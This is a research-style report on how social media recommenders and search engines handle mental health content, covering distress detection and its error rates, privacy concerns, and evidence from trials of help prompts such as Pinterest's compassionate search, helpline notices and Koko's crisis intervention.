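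Many participants knew that watching a video would bring more like it, but watched anyway. The women in Parnell and colleagues' study said they disliked eating disorder content but felt compelled to look at it, and one clicked through to the accounts behind the videos and hated herself for it. For *Media literacies, platform imaginaries and mental health influencers*, Christiansen, Page and colleagues (2026) interviewed 86 people aged 16 to 25. They heard about someone who saved eating disorder content to "punish" themselves by making more of it appear, although a save is usually one of the clearest signs that a person values something.

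The audit and the interviews seem to conflict on how easy it is to leave a topic. TikTok's avoidant accounts lost most of their mental health content within a day by skipping it, but people describe repeated efforts that changed little. *Algorithmic recommendation and adolescent mental health* (Winstone, Parsonage and colleagues, 2026) draws on the same 27 interviews and reports that participants found blocking, reporting and pressing "not interested" slow and unreliable. The difference is probably partly because software can skip every such video and has almost no viewing history to overcome. A person who has watched eating disorder videos for two years and still pauses on one in three gives the system much more mixed evidence.

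The controls for rejecting videos can also make things worse. One participant in Christiansen and colleagues' study had to keep an eating disorder video on screen while opening the menu to reject it, and heard the speaker state their own weight. Parnell and colleagues suggest that "not interested" may work least well for the people who are most ill, because they are the least able to resist watching.

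*Unraveling Entangled Feeds* (Milton, Runningen and colleagues, 2026) reports on design workshops with 21 adults who had depression, anxiety or post-traumatic stress disorder. Participants complained that watch time doesn't show whether a viewer is satisfied or enraged, and one said that a heavy video on first opening an app could affect their mood all day. But they did not want feeds to remove all heavy material, because an unexpected video about someone else's very specific experience could be comforting.

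None of these studies can show how often this happens. Parnell and colleagues interviewed 30 people and analysed only the interviews with the 17 who brought up TikTok's effects on them, and Winstone and colleagues recruited partly through mental health organisations. Participants also have to guess how the ranking works from what appears on their screens. The audit supports one of these guesses, that watching mental health content is enough to fill a feed with it, even without liking any of it.

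### What a design has to do

A recommender that treats mental health as an ordinary interest, like cookery, will tend to show people more mental health content the longer they watch it. The most direct remedy is to give watch time much less weight for such content and rely more on what people explicitly ask for. Some people who want more support would then have to ask for it. Explicit requests, such as saving a post, need limits too, because a platform shouldn't show more harmful content to someone who saves it to punish themselves.

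The amount of mental health content matters as well as the kind. If 45% of a feed is about mental health, a person who scrolls through 40 videos sees 18 on the subject, and participants in Winstone and colleagues' study described comforting content becoming intrusive as it accumulated. Milton and colleagues suggest letting people set a limit, such as ten videos a day on a heavy topic. An engaged account in the audit would have reached that limit after about 22 videos. A default limit that users could raise would protect people who never open the settings.

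Limiting the whole topic, however, removes coping advice along with posts that glamorise illness. Separating the two means judging individual videos, which the audit shows is hard. If a system's precision and recall were both 64%, it would miss more than a third of harmful videos, and more than a third of the videos it flagged would be harmless. That may be accurate enough to demote a video for one vulnerable person, but not to delete it. The system would also make mistakes in identifying who is vulnerable.

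People also need a quick way to stop seeing unwanted content. Pressing "Not interested" should stop the video at once, apply to the topic as well as the clip, and count for more than the seconds the person spent watching first. Participants in Milton and colleagues' workshops wanted to be able to reset their feeds and to keep mental health content in a separate feed that they could switch off. Signals should also automatically count for less as they age, since a person who has recovered may not want to go through a list of their former interests to delete them.

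Kelly and Sharot's labels are harder to adapt to a feed. They work by informing a choice, but a video that plays automatically starts before the person can choose. A platform could blur the video until the person decides to watch, as some workshop participants proposed for upsetting posts. It would have to test this carefully, because a person who wants to feel worse could use the labels to find videos that have that effect.

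No recommender design can rely on a single rating of each video. The same video can comfort a person at one time and harm them at another, so the platform has to keep asking people how its recommendations affect them, including some time after they have watched. Even supportive videos need trials to find out whom they help.

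## Recognising distress from searches, posts and viewing

A platform that wants to treat distressed people differently first has to recognise them. It can look for signs of distress in what people search for, write, save and watch, or ask them how they are. Every method misses some people in distress and flags others who are fine.

### Five kinds of evidence

| Evidence | What it can catch | What it misses or mistakes | How intrusive it is |
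|---|---|---|---|
| Search terms | A direct request for help or for dangerous information | People who never search about their distress; students, worried friends and people following the news | Low if the platform only answers the search, higher if it keeps it |
| Text of posts | Distress in the person's own words | People who read but don't write; jokes and quotations | Moderate for public posts, high for private messages |
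| Saved collections | An interest the person chose to keep | The reason for saving | High, since many people think of a collection as private |
| Watch time | Interests that people never put into words | The reason for watching | High, since people may not realise what it reveals |
| Asking | Feelings that leave no trace in behaviour | People who don't want to say | Open and easy to decline, though the answer is sensitive |

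Search terms are the most direct behavioural signal of distress, but they miss some people who are seriously unwell. *Harnessing Internet Search Data as a Potential Tool for Medical Diagnosis* studied 43 people aged 15 to 30 in hospital for suicidal thoughts or behaviour. Before admission, 63% had made Google searches related to suicide and 77% had looked for help. A system that checked only for suicide terms would have missed 16 of the 43. Some of the searches also had an innocent explanation. Loch and Kotov (2025), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Internet Search Data in Mental Health*, note that they included queries about *13 Reasons Why*, a television series about a girl's suicide that was on at the time.

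Some searches deserve a more urgent response than others. *Rethinking suicide related searches and their association with suicide rates* compared search volumes with suicides, attempts and hospital stays for self-harm in Indonesia and Australia. Searches about distress were unrelated to these outcomes, while searches about specific suicide methods rose and fell with attempts and suicides. Population figures can't show how much danger an individual searcher is in, but they support treating searches about methods differently from searches about distress.

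Saving a post takes more deliberate effort than watching it, but a platform could still badly misread a save, as it could with the person who saved eating disorder posts as a punishment. The meaning of a post also depends on who sees it. In *Thigh gaps and filtered snaps*, Shrestha, Xie and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 professionals and ran focus groups with 18 people who had had eating disorders. They note that a "What I eat in a day" video can lead someone at risk to count calories obsessively. Saving forty such videos is stronger evidence of interest than saving one, but the person who saved them could be ill, recovering or training as a dietitian.

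The negative reading that Kelly and Sharot measured was only weakly related to people's symptoms, and watch time is weaker evidence still. *Exploring the relationship between YouTube video characteristics and a viewer’s mental health* (Choi, Pyun and colleagues, 2024) analysed three months of viewing by 37 young adults in South Korea. Those with more stress or depression watched somewhat more violent videos, but the expected link with darker images was not statistically significant. The logs also didn't show whether people had watched each video to the end. YouTube would have that information, but not people's reasons for watching, which can change from day to day. One participant in *The Journey of Engaging With Web-Based Self-Harm and Suicide Content* supported other people online on good days and looked for support in the same place on bad ones.

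Viewing can be more revealing when the content is specific. Shrestha and colleagues cite research by Griffiths and colleagues in which TikTok recommended about 44 times as much harmful eating disorder content to people with eating disorders as to people without them. A feed like that is a strong clue that the viewer has an eating disorder. But the recommender chose those videos, so a platform that treats them as evidence about the viewer is partly measuring its own earlier decisions.

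Asking people directly avoids much of this guesswork. Comtois, Smythe and colleagues (2026), in *Study Design and Lessons Learned From Using Google Takeout Donations*, used the question "Have you attempted to kill yourself?", which earlier research had found to identify 89% of the suicide attempts that researchers recognised. That question is about the past, and volunteers in a study may be franker than people using an app. Questionnaires also make mistakes. In *Development and validation of the SuPr-10 questionnaire for suicidality assessment*, one cut-off identified 78% of the patients who had ever attempted suicide (its sensitivity, or recall) and correctly cleared only 69% of the other patients (its specificity). Still, people who answer a question know what the platform has learned from it and can correct it.

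### How well models read posts

Keywords alone are a poor guide to who is suicidal. In *Building Trustworthy Mental Health Benchmarks on Bluesky*, Chhetri, Dutta and Das (2026) collected 8,346 posts containing suicide-related terms from the social network Bluesky. A small language model, Llama-3-8B, classified only 26% as expressing the author's own suicidal thoughts. Many of the others were jokes or were about news, fiction or other people. Two people checked a sample of 276 posts. They agreed with 95% of the model's suicidal labels, but the model had identified only 55% of the posts they considered suicidal. Correcting for these errors would raise the suicidal share of the whole collection to about a third.

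When Chhetri and colleagues used the same model to detect general mental health distress, it had the opposite problem. It found 98% of the true cases in a sample of 250, but only 28% of the posts it flagged showed distress. A platform therefore can't assume that a model which rarely raises false alarms about suicide will raise as few about sadness or anxiety.

Newer models still have trouble judging how serious a post is. *Beyond the Flag* (Krishnan, Ahn and Kim, 2026) tested systems on 516 posts from a Reddit forum about suicide, which a psychiatrist had sorted into four levels, from a passing mention to an attempt or immediate danger. The study scored each system by macro F1, the average of its F1 scores for the four levels. Claude Haiku 4.5, with instructions written by the psychiatrist, did best at 0.56. The larger Claude Fable 5 scored 0.52 and GPT-5.5 scored 0.51. OpenAI's moderation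 tool, which companies use to flag content that breaks their rules, scored 0.40. It put 69 of the 123 posts from the second most serious level into the most serious one.

The moderation tool did better at separating the two more serious levels from the two milder ones, with an F1 of 0.86, but a system that called every post serious would have scored 0.79, because 65% of the posts were at the two more serious levels. The comparison may also favour the language models, since the same person wrote their instructions and decided the right answers. On short, clear statements written by clinicians, the language models did much better and the moderation tool did worse.

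These scores don't show how many of a platform's alarms would be correct. *A Survey of Large Language Models for Perception and Measurement* (2026) finds that most evaluations in this field still don't report sensitivity and specificity at thresholds that would matter to a clinician. Working out how many alarms would be correct requires both figures, along with how common crises are among the posts a system scans.

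### Why most alarms can be false

Koko is a peer-support service where people post about stressful situations and other users help them to see things differently. *Randomized Controlled Trial of an Online Machine Learning-Driven Risk Assessment* (Jaroszewski, Morris and Nock, 2019) describes software that flags posts whose writers may be in danger of serious physical harm. Morris co-founded Koko. On more than 10,000 test posts labelled by trained people, the software had a sensitivity of 0.64, a specificity of 0.98 and a precision (the share of flags that were correct) of 0.90.

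Sensitivity and specificity describe how the software treats posts of each kind. Positive predictive value also depends on the mix of posts:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

Here p is the base rate, the share of posts that signal a crisis. With Koko's rounded error rates, 90% of flags are correct only if roughly a fifth of posts signal a crisis. The share would be far lower on a general social network. The table applies the same error rates to 100,000 posts.

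| Posts that signal a crisis | Found | Missed | False alarms | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22,000 (22%) | 14,080 | 7,920 | 1,560 | 14,080 / 15,640 = 90% |
| 1,000 (1%) | 640 | 360 | 1,980 | 640 / 2,620 = 24% |
| 100 (0.1%) | 64 | 36 | 1,998 | 64 / 2,062 = 3% |

The software has the same error rates in all three rows. Ordinary posts are so much more common in the last two that wrongly flagging 2% of them produces more false alarms than there are true cases. For half the flags to be right at a base rate of 0.1%, the software would have to raise about one-thirtieth as many false alarms and still find as many crises.

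This is why testing a system on a sample in which half the cases are positive can make it look much better than it is. In *Machine learning algorithms and their predictive accuracy for suicide and self-harm*, Spittal, Guo and colleagues (2025) criticise earlier studies for using such samples. Krishnan and colleagues warn against using the mix of posts in their sample to predict how accurate alarms would be on a real platform.

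A platform can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold for a flag, but it will then miss more people. Koko instead sent posts to three human moderators whenever the software was less than 95% confident, and they answered in about 77 seconds on average. This is practical for a small service, but a large one would need many moderators. No threshold helps people who don't write anything, and about a quarter of the 39,450 people who joined Koko during the trial never posted.

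### When people say the flag is wrong

During a trial of a way to encourage people to use crisis services, Koko flagged 1,580 people, or 5.4% of those who posted, and asked them what was wrong. About two-thirds acknowledged a crisis. Of the other 34.5%, roughly half said the software had made a mistake, and the rest said they had been writing about someone else.

Jaroszewski and colleagues doubted some of these denials. The fears that keep people from seeking help, such as fear of a police visit, could also make them deny that they need it. When Koko followed up some hours later, 41% of those who had reported a mistake and 48% of those who had said the crisis was someone else's reported using a crisis service, similar to the rates in the other groups.

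It is reasonable to doubt the people who denied being in crisis, but the evidence for doing so is weak. Only 41% of flagged people answered the follow-up, and someone worried about a friend might well contact a helpline. The researchers expected only about 9.5% of flags to be wrong, but they based this on test posts, where crises may have been much more common. If the software wrongly flagged 2% of the roughly 27,700 people who posted but were not in crisis, about 550 flags would be false, or 35% of the total. This estimate is rough because people could post more than once and the moderators would have caught some mistakes, but it suggests that many of those who denied being in crisis were telling the truth.

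When someone says they don't need help, a platform can't tell whether they are being honest. It should keep the offer of help visible but stop treating them as ill.

### How much error a response can tolerate

A system that is wrong 97% of the time may still be good enough to decide who sees a link to a breathing exercise. *Using Administrative Data to Predict Suicide After Psychiatric Hospitalization* argues that designers should judge a threshold by its net benefit and not by its positive predictive value alone. In simplified form:

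net benefit = correct flags − (harm of a false flag / benefit of a correct flag) × false flags

If showing someone an unneeded exercise does a hundredth as much harm as a needed one does good, the 640 correct flags and 1,980 false ones at a base rate of 1% give a net benefit of 640 − 1,980/100, or about 620. At a base rate of 0.1%, the net benefit is still positive, at about 44. If the platform instead silently removes a topic from the person's feed, and a mistaken removal does half as much harm as a correct one does good, the net benefit at a base rate of 1% is 640 − 990, or −350. These weights are invented, but they show how the same flags can be accurate enough for one response but not for another.

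*Suicide risk assessment tools and prediction models* reports health economists' estimates that, in doctors' practices in the United States, safety planning and follow-up phone calls would be worth their cost if at least 0.8% of the people flagged would otherwise attempt suicide. The threshold for cognitive behavioural therapy, which is more expensive, was 1.7%. A platform can't simply adopt these thresholds, because they assume a specificity of 95% and a health service that can deliver the care.

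A platform that changes someone's feed in response to signs of distress should tell them and let them reverse the change, because people can't object to a mistake they don't know about.

Instagram's alerts to parents carry higher stakes than a help prompt. According to Meta's *New Alerts to Let Parents Know if Their Teen May Need Support* (2026), parents who supervise a teenager's account receive a message when the teenager tries "a few searches within a short period of time" for terms related to suicide or self-harm. The alerts have been available worldwide since August 2026. Meta says it may sometimes notify parents without real cause, and that experts agree this is the right starting point. Waiting for several searches should reduce false alarms, but a mistaken alert still reveals a teenager's searches to a parent, which can't be undone. Some teenagers may respond by searching elsewhere.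 Meta did not publish an error rate with the announcement, so outsiders can't judge whether it has set the threshold well.

The most forceful responses need evidence of severity as well as distress. Krishnan and colleagues note that a clinician might offer support and a safety plan to someone with passive thoughts of death, but would want a same-day appointment with someone who has a suicide plan and the means to carry it out. Sending emergency services to the first person could make them less willing to ask for help again. Too many alarms can also wear out the people who review them. Since current models often confuse neighbouring levels of severity, a trained person should decide whether to call emergency services.

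### One search or a lasting score

If a person types "I want to die", a search engine can show a helpline and then discard the query. Keeping a lasting score of the person's vulnerability is a very different use of the same evidence, because the score combines many signals and affects what the person sees later. *First, do no harm* (2026), for instance, proposes a ranking formula that includes each user's "latent vulnerability".

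A lasting score involves predicting what a person will do, and suicidal behaviour is much harder to predict than a post describing a crisis is to recognise. Spittal and colleagues combined 53 studies of algorithms that used sources such as health records to predict suicide or hospital treatment for self-harm. Sensitivity was between 45% and 82%, and specificity was between 91% and 95%. In the populations studied, only 6% to 17% of the people classed as high risk went on to harm themselves or die by suicide.

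Among the general public, a far smaller share of people labelled high-risk would die by suicide. If one person in 10,000 dies by suicide in a year, and people labelled high-risk have ten times the odds, about one labelled person in 1,000 will die that year. Spittal and colleagues conclude that the algorithms are too inaccurate for screening or for deciding whom to treat first, and no better than older risk scales. *Pokorny's complaint* (Nielssen, Wallace and Large, 2017) describes a 1983 study in which 96.3% of high-risk predictions were wrong and more than half of the suicides were in the low-risk group. The economic estimates leave open the possibility that cheap help is still worth offering, but they don't make the labels more accurate.

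Platforms might do better than hospitals because they see people's behaviour from hour to hour. In a small pilot study, Comtois and colleagues found that some people's searches increased and then stopped the day before a suicide attempt, while others' kept rising until the attempt. These opposite patterns will be hard to turn into a general rule. The team's larger study planned to enrol 1,000 people but managed 485, largely because people dropped out or couldn't download their own Google data. Comtois and colleagues also report that technology companies don't publish the accuracy of their suicide-risk algorithms and have so far declined to let outsiders scrutinise them.

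Suicidal thoughts also come and go, so an old score may no longer reflect the person's state. If a platform needs to remember a signal, for example to avoid recommending self-harm videos later the same evening, it can set the record to expire within hours or days. A person who wants longer protection could switch it on themselves.

### Privacy of inferred mental health

A guess that someone is depressed is sensitive information even if it is wrong. Chhetri and colleagues point out that posting publicly does not mean consenting to an intervention aimed at the person who posted. Loch and Kotov add that people in some places share phones, so one person's search could change what a relative sees.

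Standards of consent vary widely. Koko's users accepted terms that let the company collect their posts and share them for research, and the company randomly assigned them to versions of the app. Jaroszewski and colleagues themselves ask how aware people should be that an app may be experimenting on them. Comtois and colleagues showed participants a video about their study and enrolled only those who could answer questions about it. Quizzing every user would be impractical for a platform, but it could ask permission in plain words before inferring anything about their mental health from their viewing. *Causally-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Emotion-Aware Social Media Recommendation* (2025) presents a recommender that responds to users' emotions, but also warns of unintended manipulation and calls for consent, transparency and user controls.

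The most obvious misuse of distress signals is in advertising. A company that can tell when someone feels worthless could sell advertisers of diet pills or gambling the chance to reach them at that moment. Loch and Kotov want researchers to assure people that their search data will be used only for health research, not for commercial purposes. Platforms that collect distress signals to protect people should make a similar promise and keep those signals out of advertising systems. They should also keep them out of models that predict engagement, because recommenders could otherwise use them to keep distressed people scrolling.

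### Unequal accuracy

Average accuracy can hide large differences between groups. *Large language models for depression prediction* (Wang, 2024) reproduces results from a study by Rai and colleagues, in which a model trained on White people's language had a correlation of 0.39 with depression in White people but only 0.13 in Black people. The correlation for Black people was still 0.13 when the model was trained on Black people's language. *Depressive Symptoms Are Associated with Linguistic Features* mentions a possible clue, which is that frequent use of the word "I" was associated with depression only among White users.

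De Freitas (2024), in *Do “Black individuals” really display no linguistic markers of depression?*, suggests that the setting may be responsible. The data came from Facebook posts, and people who face prejudice may express their distress only in more private places. If so, more training data from public posts won't solve the problem, and reading private messages would be a serious intrusion.

Accuracy can also depend on the language of the posts. Raihan, Puspo and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Mental Health*, tested how well seven models, since superseded, detected depression and suicidal thoughts in Arabic, Bengali, Portuguese, Russian, Spanish and Thai. GPT-4 Omni's best F1 for suicidal thoughts was 0.94 in Portuguese but 0.84 in Spanish, though the two sets of posts may not have been equally difficult. When they translated the posts into English and back, both scores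 fell by 0.07. Smaller models, which are cheaper to run on billions of posts, generally scored lower, and their scores fell further after translation.

Translation doesn't always make detection worse. *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (2026) compared a model trained on Arabic calls with one trained on English translations of them. The English model found 16 of 18 high-risk calls and raised six false alarms, while the Arabic model found 12 and raised three. With so few calls, the difference could easily be due to chance.

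A company should measure how often its system misses distress and how often it flags distress wrongly, separately for each language and for the main groups of users, and decide in advance how large a gap between them it will accept. Where detection is poor, it can put a link to local help where everyone will see it, so that people can find support even if the model misses distress in the way they write.

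## Answering a distressed search and whether it leads to help

A results page is a natural place to offer help, because someone who searches for "I want to die" is waiting for a reply. The help is usually a help prompt, a notice beside or instead of the results that points to a helpline, an exercise or another source of support. Search engines began adding helpline notices to suicide-related searches in 2010. But many people in distress search for something milder, such as "work anxiety", and a suicide helpline is a poor match for those searches.

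### Pinterest's compassionate search

Pinterest, a site where people search for and save images and links, launched compassionate search in the United States in July 2019. Pinterest's *Introducing a more compassionate search experience for people in distress* describes the first version. When people searched for "stress quotes", "work anxiety" or similar terms, Pinterest offered them short, optional guided activities, such as deep breathing or a self-compassion exercise. Searches related to self-harm still led to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline, the American crisis line, within two taps.

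Later that year Pinterest began to distinguish self-harm from suicide. *New tools for managing difficult emotions* announced ten coping exercises for people who searched for terms related to self-injury. Someone who typed "self hate" and chose "redirect your energy" could start a journal and reread it a few days later, draw a nature scene or make a playlist. Pinterest reasoned that most people who injure themselves are not suicidal at that moment and want a way to cope with their emotions. It still showed the lifeline to people who seemed to be having suicidal thoughts, and also put it on the page of exercises, where people in more danger than their searches suggested could find it.

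The exercises look different from the rest of Pinterest. They fill the screen, use gentler colours and set out each step in easy-to-read type. People can't save them to a board or send them to other users. Pinterest wanted to keep people's attention on the exercise, which would be hard on an ordinary page full of pictures.

An outside company stores records of how people use Pinterest's exercises anonymously, with no link to their accounts, and Pinterest promises not to use the records for advertising or recommendations. Otherwise, someone who tried a breathing exercise might find their feed filling up with posts about anxiety, much as TikTok's feed did for the accounts that lingered on mental health videos. But the promise covers only what people do inside the exercises, and Pinterest did not say in these announcements whether the search itself could still affect later recommendations.

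The company also began showing support resources on people's own boards when the items saved there suggested distress. That could reach someone who never searches for help, though it is more intrusive than answering a search.

### What Pinterest and others offer now

The exercises spread quickly at first. Pinterest extended them to nine more countries, including Britain and India, the year after the launch (*Expanding compassionate search to nine additional countries*). By May 2022 they were available in 12 countries, with 11 more due within weeks, according to Pinterest's *Mind your Wellness* (2022).

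It is unclear how many of those countries still have them in 2026. An undated Pinterest help page lists only the United States, Germany and Brazil, but it may be out of date, because it uses a name that the American lifeline dropped in 2022.

Responses to more dangerous searches are better documented. Pinterest's *Regulation 28 Report concerning Molly Russell* (2022), a letter to the coroner who investigated the British schoolgirl's death, describes a list of more than 50,000 sensitive terms, some of which the site blocks. A teenager who searches for "suicide" gets a list of helplines and no results, and the search box does not autocomplete the word. Pinterest also promised in the letter to consult mental health experts about the resources it shows.

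By early 2025, Pinterest directed searches about self-injury, suicide and disordered eating to its partner ThroughLine's directory of more than 100 local helplines. Pinterest's *Media Literacy by Design Self-Assessment* (2025) describes this arrangement but does not mention the coping exercises. In 2026, *Safety Processes on Social Media*, a guide from 988 Lifeline, the renamed American lifeline, still directed people to a Pinterest page where they can look up support by country and state.

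YouTube handles some searches less restrictively. According to YouTube's *Crisis resource panels*, a panel offering live support may appear in the results, and users cannot dismiss it. For some searches, a pause page appears first, where the person can contact a crisis service or choose another option. A pause can interrupt an impulsive search without hiding everything the person was looking for. A block gives stronger protection from harmful results, but it may send a determined person to another site. Pinterest looks at what people search for after a block so that it can block alternative spellings too. A trial is needed to find out whether blocking or pausing leads more people to help.

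### The 88% figure

Stanford's profile of Nina Vasan, whose lab helped to design compassionate search, misreads the original figure when it states that within six months the work "led to an 88% reduction in self-harm content".

Pinterest announced in *Getting better at helping people feel better*, published for World Mental Health Day on 10 October 2019, that users' reports of self-harm content had fallen by 88% over the previous year. It attributed the fall to machine-learning software that finds and hides such content, and did not credit the exercises. Most of that year came before the July launch, and the exercises for self-harm searches did not exist yet. Pinterest had also widened its self-harm policy earlier in 2019 to let moderators hide or remove more posts, which may have contributed.

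Reports can fall by 88% without the amount of harmful content falling by as much. Suppose a site has 1,000 harmful posts, each post has 100 viewers, and one viewer in a hundred reports what they see. The site receives 1,000 reports. If software then makes the posts so hard to find that each has only 12 viewers, reports fall to 120, an 88% drop, although every post is still there.

Hiding harmful posts from most viewers is still worthwhile. But the people most at risk may be those who look for such posts, and they have little reason to report them. Reports could therefore fall sharply even if these people saw nearly as many of them as before. The 88% figure is at best indirect evidence of what the site showed people, and it doesn't measure whether anyone who searched in distress felt better.

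### What an anonymous service can measure

No published study appears to have tested whether Pinterest's exercises help the people who use them. Pinterest describes them as evidence-based, but a technique that works in therapy may not work for someone who finds it alone on a phone. In 2025 Pinterest reported that it judged its search notices mainly by how many people saw them and what those people clicked next. For the exercises, the outside company collects data such as page views and app crashes.

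Pinterest's privacy rule explains some of this gap. If the company doesn't know who used an exercise, it can't contact them a month later or check whether their searches changed. The rule also protects users from leaks and from having their records misused for advertising.

However, a platform can learn a lot without keeping such records. When someone searches for "work anxiety", it could randomly offer one of two exercises, ask how hopeless the person feels before and after, and store only the name of the exercise and the two answers. After a few thousand searches, it would know which exercise reduced hopelessness more over those few minutes. To find out how people were doing a month later, it would need to ask some of them for contact details. It should ask before assigning the exercises, so that the exercise a person gets doesn't affect whether they agree.

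### Helpline notices on search engines

Helpline notices are older and more common than exercises, but the evidence on them is thin. *Do Search Engine Helpline Notices Aid in Preventing Suicide?* (Cheng and Yom-Tov, 2019) examined whether people who saw a notice went on to look for help or for dangerous information. It analysed suicide-related searches made on Google and Bing in the United States, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Taiwan in 2016 and 2017. Microsoft, Yom-Tov's employer, owns Bing.

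The paper's abstract reports no link between showing a notice and later suicide searches, with a P value of 0.42, so chance could easily explain the difference. In the body of the paper, that P value is for a comparison between people who clicked on a notice, 38.6% of whom searched about suicide again, and people who did not click, 40.1% of whom did. People chose whether to click, so the two groups probably differed from the start. Someone who clicks may be more willing to accept help, or may be in greater danger.

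The researchers also estimated how showing a notice affected clicks on the search results. The estimate was 9.3 with a standard error of 34, which is too imprecise to show whether notices increased or decreased clicks. This is probably because Bing showed notices in the United States and the United Kingdom but not in Hong Kong or Taiwan, and the researchers had chosen the English searches because they triggered a notice. Their model could therefore barely separate the effect of a notice from the effect of living in a different place.

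Hong Kong and Taiwan offer a better comparison, because Google showed notices there and Bing did not. In Taiwan, 61% of the Google users in the sample later searched for suicide methods, against 64% of the Bing users. In Hong Kong, the figures were 36% and 26%. Neither difference was statistically significant, not even the ten-point gap in Hong Kong, so the samples were too small to detect some important effects. People who use Google may also differ from people who use Bing. Cheng and Yom-Tov concluded that notices are not associated with harm and that any benefit to search behaviour is small, but their data are too weak to establish either point.

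Search logs also do not record the most important response, a call to the hotline, because a person can dial the number on a notice without clicking on anything. *Suicide Prevention Using Google Ads* (Onie, Berlinquette and colleagues, 2023) cites reports from the United States that notices increased calls to the hotline by 10% in some cases.

The results below the notice may matter as well. When a larger share of the pages shown discouraged suicide, people were more likely to search for prevention information over the following week (a hazard ratio of 1.18). No other factor that Cheng and Yom-Tov examined predicted these searches. People who already want help may phrase their searches in ways that bring up more helpful pages, and adjusting for a few search terms would not fully remove that bias. Still, it would be a mistake to add a notice without changing the rest of the page, because in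 every place except the United Kingdom, pages that encouraged suicide or described methods attracted more than their share of clicks.

### Search advertisements and their wording

A charity can buy an advertisement that appears when someone searches for particular words. This lets researchers test help prompts without the search engine's cooperation. In their first study, Onie and colleagues ran an advertisement for the American suicide hotline for 16 days in 2019. Google showed it 16,505 times in response to suicide-related searches, people clicked on it 664 times, and 101 calls to the hotline followed, at a cost to the campaign of $13.57 per call.

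The researchers compared these rates with averages for advertising in general. The campaign's ads led to a call 0.61% of the times they were shown, whereas ads typically lead to the action the advertiser wants 0.12% of the time. This comparison is not very informative, because people searching about suicide have a much more pressing need than shoppers do.

Onie and colleagues make a better argument, which suggests that the advertisement added something whether or not Google's own notice appeared above it. If the notice appeared, some people must have skipped it and called through the advertisement. If it did not, the advertisement reached people who would otherwise have had no prompt. But people who used the advertisement might otherwise have called through the notice or looked up the number themselves. To count the extra calls, researchers would have to withhold the advertisement from a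 random half of searches and compare all the calls that followed, by any route.

The second study, in Australia in 2022, offered more than a phone number. People with experience of suicidal thoughts helped to design a website with personal stories, calming activities and descriptions of what happens when someone contacts a support service. In 19 days, Google showed the advertisements 120,881 times and people clicked on them 6,227 times. The researchers counted 1,419 of those visits as successful, but a visit qualified if the person spent more than two minutes on the site, even if they left the page open without reading it.

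About 90% of the showings followed milder searches, such as "feeling so alone" or "debt". Only 223 followed searches for a specific suicide method, and these produced four clicks and no successful visits. The campaign was therefore good at reaching unhappy people but hardly reached the searchers who may be in the most danger.

In this study, researchers randomised only whether visitors saw a general page or one designed for their age group. The published counts give a success rate of about 25% for the general page and 21% for the tailored ones. Tailoring by age therefore brought no benefit, although the groups were uneven in size. Among visitors aged 18 to 24 who had made milder searches, only 9% of visits to their tailored page succeeded.

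The team then tested whether a prompt should mention suicide. Some of its advisers thought the word would put off people who do not see themselves as suicidal. Others thought avoiding it would add to the stigma and make the offer seem less relevant. For *The Effect of Explicit Suicide Language in Engagement With a Suicide Prevention* (Onie, Armstrong and colleagues, 2024), the team wrote matching advertisements that differed mainly in their opening words, such as "Looking for some support?" and "Are you feeling suicidal?".

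| What the person searched for | Click rate without the word "suicide" or "suicidal" | Click rate with it |
|---|---|---|
| Milder distress, such as "feeling so alone" | 5.11% | 2.77% |
| Suicidal thoughts, such as "I want to die" | 3.50% | 4.93% |
| Help, such as "suicide help" | 6.33% | 8.85% |

Explicit wording nearly halved clicks after milder searches but raised them by about 40% after other searches. The rise among people who searched in suicidal terms narrowly missed statistical significance. (The paper's text swaps the last two rows, but its statistics fit this order.) The wording did not affect what people did after clicking.

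One set of advertisements ran in March and the other in August, so the season or changes at Google could have affected the results. But a general fall in interest would have lowered all three rates, and they moved in opposite directions, so the wording is the more likely explanation. The results support Pinterest's decision to answer "work anxiety" with an offer of activities and keep the lifeline for more serious searches, at least if the aim is to get people to click.

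### Answering people's fears: the Koko trial

Many people who see a helpline number have reasons not to call it. In the trial on the peer-support service Koko, Jaroszewski and colleagues tested whether answering those reasons would lead more people to use crisis services. They asked Koko's users why they had ignored the services it suggested, and coded 245 of the replies. They then wrote short answers to five common concerns. For instance, Koko told people who feared that a call would bring the police that this happens in fewer than 1% of cases.

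The researchers left out one common reason, that people believed they were not in danger and could cope alone. The researchers could not tell whether this was true, and contradicting someone who was right could have driven that person away.

Koko randomly assigned everyone who joined over six weeks in 2017 to one of two versions of its service. It showed all 1,580 people it flagged as possibly in crisis a list of services suited to their country and problem. The 805 people in the control group then carried on as usual. Koko asked the other 775 how likely they were to use the listed services, and 21.8% answered "very likely". The rest saw a menu of the five concerns and could tap any that applied.

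More than half chose "I just want to chat", 43% did not want anyone to call the police, and 31% felt their thoughts were too intense to share. About a fifth did not trust professionals, and 14% had no phone.

Some hours later, Koko asked everyone whether they had tried any of the services. People typically answered about 11 hours after first seeing the list.

| | List only | List, question and answers to concerns |
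|---|---|---|
| People identified as possibly in crisis | 805 | 775 |
| Answered the follow-up | 327 | 325 |
| Reported using a crisis service | 130 | 159 |
| As a share of those who answered | 39.8% | 48.9% |
| As a share of everyone identified | 16.1% | 20.5% |

Among the 652 people who answered, 41.3% of the total, use of crisis services was 23% higher in relative terms for those offered the extra steps, a difference of about nine percentage points. On that basis, Koko would have to offer the steps to 11 people for one more to use a service. The plausible relative increase ranges widely, from 3% to 46%.

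The last row counts everyone who did not answer as not having used a service. The difference then shrinks to 4.4 percentage points, or about 34 more people out of 775 (one in every 23). (Jaroszewski and colleagues report a ratio of 1.20 for this comparison, but their percentages give 1.27.) That would be a worthwhile gain from a few automated messages if the answers were accurate.

But people may not have answered accurately. Koko had just urged one group to use the services, and people in that group may have felt more pressure to say they had used them. Because the service is anonymous, Koko could not check their answers against call records. Morris, who co-founded Koko, also had an interest in a good result.

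It is also unclear which part of the prompt worked. Koko asked only one group how likely they were to use the services, and answering that question might itself lead some people to use them. Reading more of the answers did not make people more likely to use a service, which somewhat supports this explanation. A trial with a third group, who got the question but not the answers, could separate the two effects.

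About 16% of the people who replied to the follow-up had used a crisis text line, while 5% had called a suicide hotline. This fits the popularity of "I just want to chat". A prompt that offers only a phone number may miss many people who would accept help by text.

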